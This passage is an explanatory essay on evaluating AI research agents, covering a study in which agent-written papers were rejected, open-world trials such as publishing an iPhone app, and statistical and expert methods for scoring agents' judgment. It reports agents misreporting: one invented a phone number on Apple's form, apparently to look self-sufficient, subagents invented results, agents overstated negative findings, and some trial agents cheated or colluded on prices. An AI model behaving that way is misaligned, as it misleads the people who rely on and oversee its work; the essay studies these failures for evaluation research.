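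During the extra day, the agent spent nine hours testing a new method on three processors. The method failed decisively, and the agent recorded the failure and stopped. So it could try something new, but it did so only after the original deadline, when little time was left for another attempt.

### The TabPFN run

The TabPFN agent considered six approaches, including the use of signals inside the model, such as how strongly it attended to particular examples. The agent rejected all six within 14 hours and never tried another, although about 106 hours remained before the original deadline.

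The agent's exploration continued into the second day, and a critic subagent twice refused to approve it before agreeing. The agent then committed to its main finding 40 hours earlier than planned. It decided to argue that no detector based on the model's internal signals could work, instead of presenting one.

The first part of the argument covered cases where the new rows look the same as before but their correct answers have changed. No detector can notice this without seeing the answers, so this part is true but not very informative. The second part was the claim that when the rows themselves change, signals from inside the model give no advantage over methods that ignore them, but six failed attempts can't support a claim about every possible signal.

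Such failures prove little when the tests are small. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each of six ideas independently has a 20 per cent chance of working, so the probability that at least one works is 74 per cent. If small tests detect a working idea only 30 per cent of the time, six failures lower that probability only to 62 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for tests that detect a working idea 90 per cent of the time.

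Nguyen wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent tried don't work. The agent was therefore probably right to drop them, although its conclusion was stronger than its evidence justified. Testing the same six ideas more thoroughly probably wouldn't have saved the paper, because the agent needed a different idea.

The agent did much of the remaining work carefully. When four rented machines kept crashing, it traced the problem to a missing directory. When a test on a second model seemed to reverse the negative finding, it checked the statistics and found an error. It put the draft through ten rounds of review and revision, and submitted the final version two hours before the extended deadline.

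### Why the human authors rejected both papers

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, objected that the agent had picked its five traits (formal, cheerful, verbose, cautious and technical) for no clear reason. The agent mainly measured a trait by training a model on text typical of it, then counting how many words in the model's output came from a list of words typical of that trait. This was also a doubtful proxy, because a model trained on cheerful text will use more cheerful words whether or not its behaviour has changed in any other way.

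Africa did find one result interesting. Other researchers have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely. The agent saw no wider misbehaviour when it trained a model on data that copied only the style of such answers. Africa thought this might be because the agent had made its own small training set, so even this finding is tentative.

Nguyen gave the TabPFN paper the lowest possible score. He thought its one respectable result was a simple detector that used only the model's predictions and beat two earlier detectors on artificial changes in the data. It scored 0.76 on artificial changes but only 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. He also thought the detector largely copied existing methods.

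### Rejections answered with caveats

Most of these criticisms would not have surprised the agents, because their AI reviewers had already made them. The figures below come from the first version of the paper by Kirgis and colleagues:

| | Personas agent | TabPFN agent |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review scores, in order | 3, 4, 4 and 4 out of 10 | 4 out of 10, ten times |
| Weaknesses listed, first and last self-review | 10 and 20 | 11 and 10 |
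| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Accept, twice | Accept, twice |
| Human author's score | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Spent on model use | $1,130 of $3,000 | $1,235 of $3,000 |
| Spent on processors | $392 of $500 | $69 of $100 |

In its last self-review, the TabPFN agent noted that six hand-designed measures could not show that internal signals have no advantage, which Nguyen considered the worst flaw. The personas agent's reviewer noticed the hand-picked traits and asked whether a fixed list of words could measure verbosity at all.

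The agents usually responded by narrowing a claim or adding a caveat, until they could describe the paper as honest. Caveats make a paper more accurate, but they don't give it a result worth reading. Nguyen called the TabPFN paper commendably honest but gave it 1 out of 6. Africa complained that the other agent hedged so heavily he could hardly tell what it had done.

The form of the reviews made them harder to use. Each listed serious and trivial faults together, and the agents gave both similar weight. The verdicts also conflicted, because the Stanford tool always recommended acceptance and the self-reviews never did. Both agents cited the Stanford verdict in their final reports. Even the negative verdicts were too mild, because "weak reject" suggests a paper that needs only a little more work.

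After several revisions with no change in the score, the TabPFN agent had reason to doubt that another would help. Ten identical scores are evidence about whether revising works, but they could also mean that the reviewer gives every paper 4 out of 10. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because both papers deserved rejection. Giving the same reviewer the human authors' papers would help settle the question.

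### Dropping ideas but keeping the paper

The agents seem to have made opposite mistakes. They abandoned ideas after small tests, then held on to a weak paper through days of bad reviews. The two mistakes are consistent because an agent could drop an idea and still have a paper to submit, by reporting the failed test as a finding or making a smaller claim. Starting again would have left it with nothing to submit for a while, and possibly at the deadline.

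The order of work made this worse. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, so each time it dropped an idea, it moved on to a less interesting one. Africa noticed this during the personas run.

The TabPFN agent switched once, from building a detector to arguing against detectors. This was a change of strategy if its goal was to produce a publishable paper, but if its goal was to build the detector in the original question, it abandoned that goal. After that, both agents made only local revisions, such as extra checks and repeated experiments.

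Telling the agents to be more persistent might have helped them test their ideas properly, but it might also have made them less willing to abandon their papers. They could have decided in advance, and separately, how thoroughly to test each idea and after how many rejections they would go back to exploring.

### Five failure modes

From the logs, Kirgis and colleagues identify five ways in which the agents failed:

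- They misjudged what makes research good enough to publish.
- They didn't find creative solutions to faults in their research design.
- They didn't backtrack from failing approaches at the level of the whole project.
- They managed time and money poorly.
- They followed their instructions less and less as the run went on, which Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift.

Instruction drift is the easiest to confirm. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. The TabPFN agent never used its one credit for refine.ink, the best of the three outside reviewing tools. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents lost track of such rules when the scaffold compacted their context. They also count the short exploration as a broken rule, but this was partly a flaw in the rule, which allowed a subagent to waive the 48-hour requirement,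 and the personas agent needed only one approval.

Both agents left about 60 per cent of their model budget unused, but their processor credit was nearer its limit, with $108 left in one run and $31 in the other. They could have afforded much more reading, thinking and redesign, but not many more large experiments. But they had no reason to save the money, since Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use it and neither paper met the standard the agents were aiming for.

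Agents have stopped early in other tests too. On PostTrainBench, where agents train small models within a time limit, people had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early, according to a note on the leaderboard. Kirgis and colleagues think that agents have learned from human writing how long work takes, and that the agents don't realise how many times they could revise a paper in a few hours.

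### Why the agents didn't start again

Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' main weakness as a lack of creative problem solving, although some of their coauthors disagree. The human authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, which counts against a general lack of creativity. The agents struggled after those ideas had failed, when they had to redesign an experiment or look at the question in a new way.

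Poor judgment explains the agents' early choices, the small tests and the hand-picked data, better than it explains their later failure to rethink their approach. By then, the reviewers were supplying much of the judgment that the agents lacked.

Some coauthors suspect fixation, which they call epistemic lock-in, where an agent is so committed to one view of the problem that new evidence no longer changes it. Asking a subagent with no record of earlier attempts to approach the question afresh might have helped. Both agents used subagents constantly for other work but rarely for this. In the handover test from the section on escalation, a new agent told which approaches had failed should do much better if fixation was the problem, but not if the agents had run out of ideas. The logs alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, or to tell whether past effort mattered in itself.

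A bug in the OpenClaw scaffold could also have contributed. It forced 14 resets in the TabPFN run and 5 in the personas run, and the agent lost some context each time. Kirgis and colleagues found no corresponding difference in quality between the runs, but two runs on different questions are weak evidence. A reader commenting on *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology's essay about the study, argued that budgeting, calling in reviewers and deciding when to stop exploring may depend more on the scaffold than on the model.

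After pilot runs with Opus 4.8, the team gave the logs to Claude Fable 5, a stronger model, and asked it to fix the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to address the main problems. Extended reasoning did help. The pilots had run without it, and their papers were so poor that the team didn't send them to the human authors.

The assignment also pushed the agents to overstate their results, because it required a paper and offered no way to report that six days had not been enough. The TabPFN question also assumed that a detector was possible. An agent with six failed attempts could meet the requirement only by presenting them as a finding, so an option to submit a progress report might have prevented the exaggerated conclusion. The lack of that option does not explain why the agent stopped looking for new approaches on the second day, since a working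 detector would have satisfied the assignment far better.

Poor judgment best explains the early part of both runs. Fixation and a shortage of ideas are both plausible explanations for the later part, and the study gives no evidence to tell them apart. The lack of an option to abstain helps explain why the result was a negative paper.

### A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol

To check that the failures weren't limited to one model or scaffold, Kirgis and colleagues gave the TabPFN question to GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. They kept the budgets and nearly all the instructions the same. If the agent stopped before using up its budgets, a program had another copy of the model review the paper and then set the agent to work again.

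The agent wrote down its hypotheses before testing them and honestly reported another negative result. Its experiments were again too small, and the AI reviewers rejected its drafts. Kirgis and colleagues report no score from the human authors for this paper, so they base the comparison on their own reading and the AI reviews.

They conclude that the rerun reproduced nearly all of the failure modes, but this agent managed its resources in the opposite way. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of that time to try different hypotheses and began to scale up a promising one only when most of the money was gone. The few hundred dollars left for writing covered only a couple of drafts. The agent also found and used a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the first agents had relied almost entirely on artificial ones.

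The Claude agents had cut exploration short, while this agent explored for so long that it could not properly test what it found. The rerun is therefore good evidence that a different model and scaffold don't fix the problem by themselves. It is weaker evidence that the two failures had the same cause. The instructions were nearly the same both times, so the rerun can't rule them out as a cause.

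### How far to trust the grades

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This might have influenced their reviews. Africa, for example, wrote that the agent had missed the point of his own team's paper, in an aside that he said he wouldn't put in a real review. Both reviewers were also coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team had helped to write the original TabPFN paper.

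Blind graders might have been more lenient, but they probably would still have rejected both papers, because the page limit isn't a matter of judgment and the agents' own reviewers found many of the same faults. Outsiders can check some of the evidence because Kirgis and colleagues released the prompts, reviews and logs, except for the TabPFN agent's paper and detailed logs, which they held back because the human paper was still private.

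The study also did not compare the agents with humans working under the same limits. The original researchers had months and far more computing power. The results therefore show that the agents fell short of a top conference's standard, but not that a researcher with six days and the same budget would have done better.

The core team acknowledges that its members' existing views could have affected the design and their reading of the logs. Some members are known for arguing that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves into runaway superintelligence any time soon, and a finding that agents can't do open-ended research fits that view. The team recruited coauthors with different views and wants critics to join future core teams. MINT Lab's news digest *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that Arvind Narayanan, who leads the project with Kapoor, is "very open" to the possibility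 that the limits on judgment and creativity will shift quickly.

Before seeing any results, twelve of the coauthors also made predictions:

| Prediction | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A paper earns a weak accept or better | Median chance of 30% | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| An agent gives a novel, defensible answer or impresses a reviewer | Median chance of 60% | Minor findings of interest |
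| The agent takes shortcuts that a skilled researcher wouldn't | 10 of 12 said yes | Small tests and hand-picked data |
| The agent gets stuck in errors it can't fix | 9 of 11 | It fixed all but one |
| The agent reports results selectively | 7 of 11 | No significant case found |

MINT Lab says both medians held up. But two rejections can't show that 30 per cent was right, since they would also fit 5 or 50 per cent. The agents met the second criterion only on a generous reading, because neither answered its question. The last two rows are more informative. The agents handled the engineering well and gave up attractive claims when the data went against them, whereas most of the forecasters had expected technical breakdowns and slanted reporting. Five times, a subagent misreported or invented a result, and each time the main agent caught it.

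### How other research agents are scored

Laboratories have described much more successful research agents. The difference lies partly in how they keep score.

Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* treats Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions as a sign of progress towards self-improvement. A language model judged the sessions. In another Anthropic project, the Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, several agents looked for better ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Each attempt received a score based on the trained model's performance, and Anthropic reported that the agents outperformed a limited human baseline. Weco, a company that builds research agents, claimed evidence of self-improvement after its agent spent eight days rebuilding its own research software, keeping only the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

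OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Outsiders can't check this claim, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page safety document for the models doesn't mention it.

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) comes closer to a shadow evaluation. It uses five prominent conference papers, keeping the data, the scoring code and the older methods that the human authors had tried to beat, but removing each paper's own method. The agent has to propose new hypotheses, run experiments and try to beat the older methods on the paper's own measures. The five papers are divided into 39 smaller tasks, which are scored by code. Because the papers were already public, a model may have learned the missing methods in training.

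If ResearchGym had included the TabPFN question, the agent would have received datasets and a program that scored its detector on them. It would have known after every attempt whether its detector was improving, and it could not have submitted an argument that detectors don't work. It would still have had to invent a method, but it would not have had to decide which datasets made a fair test, a choice the TabPFN agent made badly.

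The laboratories' successes are therefore compatible with these rejections. When a program can score every attempt, an agent can try hundreds of variations and keep the best, even if it judges any single variation poorly. Kirgis and colleagues accept that much of the work of improving AI may be scorable in this way, and that they don't know how much depends on open-ended research.

### Tests of newer models

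Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. No follow-up seems to have appeared by early October 2026, and stronger models have come out since the study.

Claude Fable 5 was available during the study, but Anthropic had limited its abilities in advanced AI research. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that a filter screened prompts on several subjects, including AI engineering. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the prompts that the filter caught. A test of Fable 5 as a researcher might therefore have partly been another test of Opus 4.8.

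Another experiment suggests that newer models are better at noticing when an approach rests on a wrong assumption, one of the skills the agents lacked. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a task in which agents had to estimate a material's thermal properties using a simulator. The agents weren't told that the simulator might be missing some real physics. When it was, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning level, and older models didn't recover at all.

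This task has right answers, and its designers planted the fault for the agents to find. A research agent working on an unpublished question can't be sure that an answer exists. If six of its ideas fail in a row, the assumption behind all six may be wrong, the tests may have been too small, or there may be nothing to find.

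## How judgment can be scored when no answer is known

Kirgis and colleagues graded two research papers, but they learned most of what they report by reading the agents' logs. Their shadow evaluation is an example of what Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call open-world evaluations in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. Reading logs closely can show what an agent did and why, but it is harder to tell whether the agent chose well, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

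### Long tests in real conditions

Kapoor and colleagues argue that benchmarks can mislead in both directions. A task precise enough for a program to score is also precise enough for a developer to train on, so a high score may overstate what a model can do elsewhere. A low score may understate it, for example when a website's check for automated visitors stops an agent that could have done the rest of the task. An open-world evaluation has most of these features:

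- It takes place in a real setting, with live users or services.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There is only one task, or a few.
- People may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
- The evaluators rely mainly on reading the logs, not on an average score.

No single feature is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten such trials from February 2025 to March 2026, and some of them ran in closed test environments:

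| Trial | Task | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Plays Pokémon | Play a children's video game | Not disclosed | Some progress, but stuck in one area for about 80 hours |
| AI Village | Fundraising and other goals | About $50,000 a year | Weeks of sustained work, with invented facts and unproductive loops |
| Project Vend | Run a shop | Not disclosed | Better results in the second phase, but customers could still manipulate the agent |
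| Cursor's browser | Build a web browser | $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed simple sites; far from ready for users |
| C compiler | Build a program that translates code for a computer to run | About $20,000 | Handled the Linux kernel, but produced inefficient code |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Do three parts of a researcher's job | $20 to $200 a month | Partial success; failed at basic screen operations |
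| Codex design tool | Build a design program | About $200 | Worked for 25 hours; no independent check |
| Next.js rebuild | Recreate a web framework | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original, with much help from existing software and tests |
| Training a computer | Train a model to work as a general-purpose computer | $20 to $200 a month | One agent succeeded with human guidance; both cheated when working alone |
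| Nanochat | Speed up the training of a small language model | Under $100 | Cut training time by 11% in two days |

Most of these tasks were to build or improve software, and several came with tests that a program could run. Only AI Village and Project Vend had agents spend weeks working out for themselves what to aim for or how to make money. "Open-world" describes a test's setting and "open-ended" describes its goal, so an agent in a real setting can still have a fully verifiable task. Most of the survey is therefore evidence about how well agents carry out a strategy rather than how well they choose one.

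### Publishing an app

For their own first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, including security certificates, a public privacy policy and Apple's review forms, than in the code. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw and had its own Mac, email address and developer account. The researchers told it that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help.

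The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app 10 days later. People intervened five times, but four of these were because Apple's rules reserve some steps for a person or because the scaffold crashed. In the fifth, avoidable case, the agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details it already had, then recovered by finding a stored access key.

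The logs also showed that the agent made up a phone number when filling in Apple's form, a problem not reflected in the count of interventions. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a second error and suggest that telling the agent about the evaluation may have contributed. If so, the agent improved its score on a proxy measure, the number of requests for help, by inventing information.

The trial cost about $1,000. Making and submitting the app cost only $25, and the rest was spent on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent began giving these checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes, which cut the cost from $35 to $3 an hour. At $35 an hour, ten days of checking would have cost $8,400. Nobody had asked the agent to change how it checked, and a record of only success or failure would not have shown the change.

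The trial tested judgment only slightly, because its goal, getting an app into the store, was verifiable. Apple also raised no objections, so the agent never had to decide whether to revise a rejected app or try a different one. Approval was only a rough guide to quality, because the app has a sound switch that does nothing and the agent's screenshot for the store had obvious formatting errors.

### What one run can show

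A single success can't show how often an agent would succeed, and differences between runs may be larger than differences between agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept both points and say these tests can't rank models cleanly. They aim to give early warning of what agents can do under favourable conditions, and one success is enough to show that something is possible, so they told Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it. When evaluators can run more attempts, they recommend reporting success rates over many attempts or per dollar spent.

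This defence works better for abilities than for judgment. Someone choosing an agent to run a fundraiser wants to know how often it gives up too early, and can't learn that from the agent's best run. They can't learn it from one bad run either, although the log of that run may show a cause worth testing in other runs.

Evaluators also have considerable discretion. Kapoor and colleagues blamed the crash on the infrastructure rather than the agent, which they acknowledge was a judgment call. Their survey lists AI Village as having human help only during set-up, although viewers helped the agents throughout the 2025 fundraiser. Kapoor and colleagues argue that intervention is useful because it gets an agent past irrelevant obstacles, as long as evaluators record when, why and how they stepped in.

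Nobody can repeat such a test exactly, partly because the web changes and may later contain hints or solutions. Kapoor and colleagues accept this because standardising a task removes much of what makes it realistic. They published their logs so that others could check the analysis, but logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, and even careful readers may miss something. The researchers found the invented phone number only in a later review.

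An evaluator could also choose tasks where success is easy to recognise, or publish only the impressive runs. Kapoor and colleagues don't list this risk among the limitations, but they plan to announce their tests publicly and run a new one every month or two, which would make failures harder to hide. Publishing a list of every task they had considered or attempted would help more.

Their six recommendations are to state what ability the test measures, record interventions, analyse and publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, rehearse the test, and report the cost. Someone monitoring the agent might have caught the phone number before the agent submitted it. None of the six covers how to score a choice between strategies.

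### How many runs a comparison needs

One approach is to run both strategies many times and compare the averages. In an invented example, one fundraising strategy raises $1,000 on average and another raises $800. Results vary between runs with a standard deviation of $600 for each strategy. The evaluator accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of $200, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of runs needed for each strategy is:

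n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (600 ÷ 200)² ≈ 141

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The last term compares the variation between runs with the gap the evaluator wants to detect. Because it is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. The same formula gives the smallest gap that a smaller test would reliably detect:

| Runs of each strategy | Smallest gap detected with 80% power | Chance that the worse strategy has the higher average |
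|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,380 | 41% |
| 5 | $1,060 | 30% |
| 20 | $530 | 15% |
| 141 | $200 | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the evaluator knows the standard deviation. If the evaluator had to estimate it from the same ten runs, the $1,060 would rise to about $1,200. If each strategy were run only once, as in the two AI Village fundraisers, the worse strategy would win almost as often as the better one.

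The full comparison takes 282 runs. If each cost as much as the app trial, the total would be about $282,000. The evaluator could get by with fewer runs by making them more alike, for example by using the same simulated donors. Halving the standard deviation to $300 would cut the number needed to about 35 runs of each strategy.

Even a large comparison shows only which strategy does better on average. An agent that chose the $800 strategy may have had good reason to think it was better, so evaluators also need a way to assess the decision.

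### Good decisions with bad results

People are tempted to judge a decision by its result, even when the result was partly luck. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested this in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people everything the decision-maker had known, plus the outcome. In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 descriptions of medical decisions and rated the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

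In one case, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions.

Across all the matched cases, good outcomes raised the ratings by an average of 0.70 points. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. The original group was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 people, also found the effect.

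Another experiment used bets, where nobody could suspect that the decision-maker had extra information. A man could take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. When he took the bet, people rated his decision 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost, on a scale from −30 to 30. When he took the certain $200, the rating still depended on how the bet would have turned out. It was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

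Baron and Hershey don't say evaluators should always ignore outcomes. A bad result can be evidence of a bad decision when the evaluator doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Results can also improve estimates for later decisions of the same kind. For example, several failed email campaigns are a reason to expect less from the next one.

Agent logs make it easier to judge a decision separately from its outcome, because they record nearly everything the agent had seen. An evaluator can show graders the log only up to the point where the agent changed strategy, and ask whether the evidence justified the change. The graders should see only what was still in the agent's context, since the agent may have lost earlier facts when the scaffold summarised its record. They also need to know how much time and money the agent had left.

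### Five ways to score a choice

Evaluators can score an agent's choices in several ways, each of which needs different information:

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Final result | An agreed measure and many runs | Mixes judgment with luck and execution |
| Distance from a reference strategy | A good strategy to compare with | The reference may be wrong, or use facts the agent couldn't know |
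| Expert grading | Specialists with time to read the work | Experts disagree and may share biases |
| Model grading by rubric | Written criteria, checked against other evidence | Grades can be consistent but wrong |
| Rerunning from the decision point | A saved situation that the evaluator can copy | Rarely possible outside a simulation |

An agent's earnings can be compared with an estimate of what a reference strategy would earn, such as the $63,000 estimate in Vending-Bench. Unlike a ranking of agents, this gives a fixed standard, but the gap doesn't show which decisions lost the money.

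Designers who build the test environment themselves can calculate the best possible result and compare an agent's result with it. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) does this for several business tasks. In one, an agent has 100 attempts to find the best set of products to buy within a budget. After each attempt, it learns how good its plan was, but not the formula behind the score. On the hardest version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the three main models tested, scoring 54.6 out of 100. The score measures how good a plan the agent found, but not whether it searched sensibly.

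Model grading is cheaper than expert grading. OpenAI designed GDPval, a test of professional work, to be graded by human experts, but Kapoor and colleagues note that people commonly report results from a version graded by a language model. A model can apply a rubric to thousands of logs, but evaluators still have to check that its grades are meaningful. In Oota and colleagues' tests, the grades for plans were not.

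A narrower rubric would be easier to check. It might cover whether the agent named an alternative, or said beforehand what result would make it stop. A model can usually find these statements in a log. But if developers trained agents on such a rubric, the agents might learn to write these statements without changing what they do.

Rerunning from the decision point is the most direct method. The evaluator saves the situation just before the agent decides, makes many copies, and has the agent continue with its strategy in half of them and switch in the rest. Because all the copies share the same history, earlier luck can't explain a difference in results between the two halves. Andon Labs used part of this method when it replayed the dismissal at its shop, but it compared only the models' choices, not the later results.

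A good decision can still score badly in these reruns if every copy contains the same hidden facts. In the first section's example, outreach still had about a one in ninety chance of being a good strategy after five hours without a donation. If the saved situation was that rare case, staying would do better in nearly every rerun, even though the agent's evidence justified leaving. The evaluator should vary the hidden facts between copies, in proportion to how likely each possibility was given what the agent had seen.

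Nobody can make such copies in a real shop or fundraiser, so the best substitute is probably to have several experts grade shortened logs independently, although they will often disagree.

### How much expert graders disagree

The NeurIPS conference has measured this disagreement twice. In 2014, its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, chose 170 of the 1,678 submitted papers and sent each to two separate committees. They describe the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Each paper normally had at least three reviewers and a senior researcher overseeing them, so the experiment compared group decisions rather than individual opinions.

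*Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) reports the results for the 166 papers that remained after four withdrawals. Both committees accepted 22 and rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. They agreed on 74 per cent of the papers, but much of that agreement arose because most papers were rejected. When one committee accepted a paper, the other also accepted it only about half the time. If they had chosen at random at the same acceptance rate, the other would have accepted it about a quarter of the time.

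That figure is uncertain because so few papers were accepted. *Double-Anonymous Review for Robotics* (2024) reports an expected overlap of between 38 and 64 per cent. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021, again with about a tenth of submissions, and found that a second round of reviewing would still have changed about half the list of accepted papers (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

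A single expert's grade is therefore weak evidence for small differences between agents. Averaging several independent grades reduces random disagreement, but it doesn't correct an error that all the graders share or settle a disagreement about values. For example, if every grader knows that a campaign raised little money, adding more graders won't remove outcome bias.

### Tendencies where no choice is correct

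Some choices have no correct answer because they depend on what someone values. Fish and colleagues study these choices with what they call litmus tests, which measure which way an agent leans when two reasonable aims conflict. Unlike a benchmark score, the result does not show which agent is better.

In the first test, an agent assigns workers to tasks for 30 rounds. It has to maximise the company's revenue and keep the workers' pay similar, without being told how much each aim matters. Giving the largest tasks to the most productive workers raises revenue but makes pay less equal. A score of 1 means the agent pursued only revenue, and 0 means it pursued only equal pay.

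An agent that was bad at both aims could also score near the middle. Fish and colleagues therefore ran the task again with only one of the aims, to check that the agent could achieve it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.95 out of 1 for reliability and GPT-4o scored 0.92, so their results probably reflect a tendency rather than a lack of ability. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.71, so its result is less certain.

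The second test asks a model to choose repeatedly between $100 now and a larger sum later, then works out the interest rate that best explains its choices. In the third, two agents selling rival products set prices for 300 rounds, and a higher score means that prices were further above the competitive level:

| | Efficiency (1) or equality (0) | Yearly interest rate | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
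| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.16 | 11.9% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 8.0% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 0.07 | 7.0% | 0.71 |

All three models favoured equality over efficiency, GPT-4o most strongly. These are 2024 models, so the scores matter less now than the method. A benchmark would be a poor fit, as the pricing test shows. Higher prices can earn both sellers more, as they did for the cartels in Vending-Bench, but few people outside the two companies would call that a better result.

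Evaluators could measure persistence in the same way. They could give an agent the outreach problem from the first section without the starting odds, then count how many empty hours it waits before switching. Several answers would be reasonable because agents can start with different expectations. To check reliability, they would supply the odds and see whether the agent switched at about the right time. A user could then choose a more patient or less patient agent to suit the job.

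### Assigning a decision procedure at random

A litmus test describes how an agent tends to decide, but not whether deciding differently would bring better results. Researchers can test that by teaching a decision procedure to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's results with everyone else's, without having to judge whether any particular pivot was right.

Arnaldo Camuffo and three colleagues studied two groups of Italian start-ups, 116 firms in all, in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020). Both groups attended ten training sessions on getting market feedback and judging whether an idea was feasible. They also taught one group to work like scientists by writing down a theory of why the business should succeed, drawing testable predictions from it, and revising their beliefs after each test. The researchers then followed the firms for about a year.

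According to Innovation Growth Lab, which helped fund this line of research, 49 per cent of the founders taught the scientific approach pivoted at least once, compared with 21 per cent of the others. The first group's firms also had higher average revenue. Because both groups had the same number of sessions, extra attention from instructors is unlikely to explain the difference.

In *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024) combined this trial with three later ones in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in all. They defined a radical pivot as a major change to what a firm offered or to whom it sold. Founders taught the scientific approach were more likely to make one or two radical pivots, and less likely to make none or more than two. They were also 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project.

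More abandoned projects could mean better judgment or too much doubt. Camuffo and colleagues favour the first explanation, arguing that the training helps founders recognise weak ideas. Trained firms' revenue grew faster on average, which supports this. But many firms earned nothing, so a few successful ones could have a large effect on the average. The trials can't show which of the abandoned businesses would have succeeded.

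The 2024 paper says the researchers preregistered all four trials, meaning they recorded their plans in advance. However, the AEA RCT Registry entry for the first trial, *A Scientific Approach to Decision-Making* (2020), became public in October 2020, almost four years after that trial ended. That date therefore doesn't confirm that the researchers set the trial's measures beforehand.

The larger sample mattered because the first trial was too small to estimate the effect on abandoned projects precisely. About 34 per cent of all the firms abandoned their projects. Adapting the earlier formula to percentages suggests that detecting a rise of 9.8 points around that level takes about 360 firms in each group. The first trial had roughly 58 firms per group, and the four trials together had about 380 per group.

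The same design would suit agents. An evaluator could run several hundred simulated fundraisers and, in a random half, tell the agent to write down what result would make it quit before it tries a strategy. Comparing the money raised in the two halves would show whether the instruction helps. If it raised the average from $800 to $1,000 and the standard deviation was still $600, the trial would again need about 141 runs in each group. It might need fewer, because copies of one agent differ less than human founders do.
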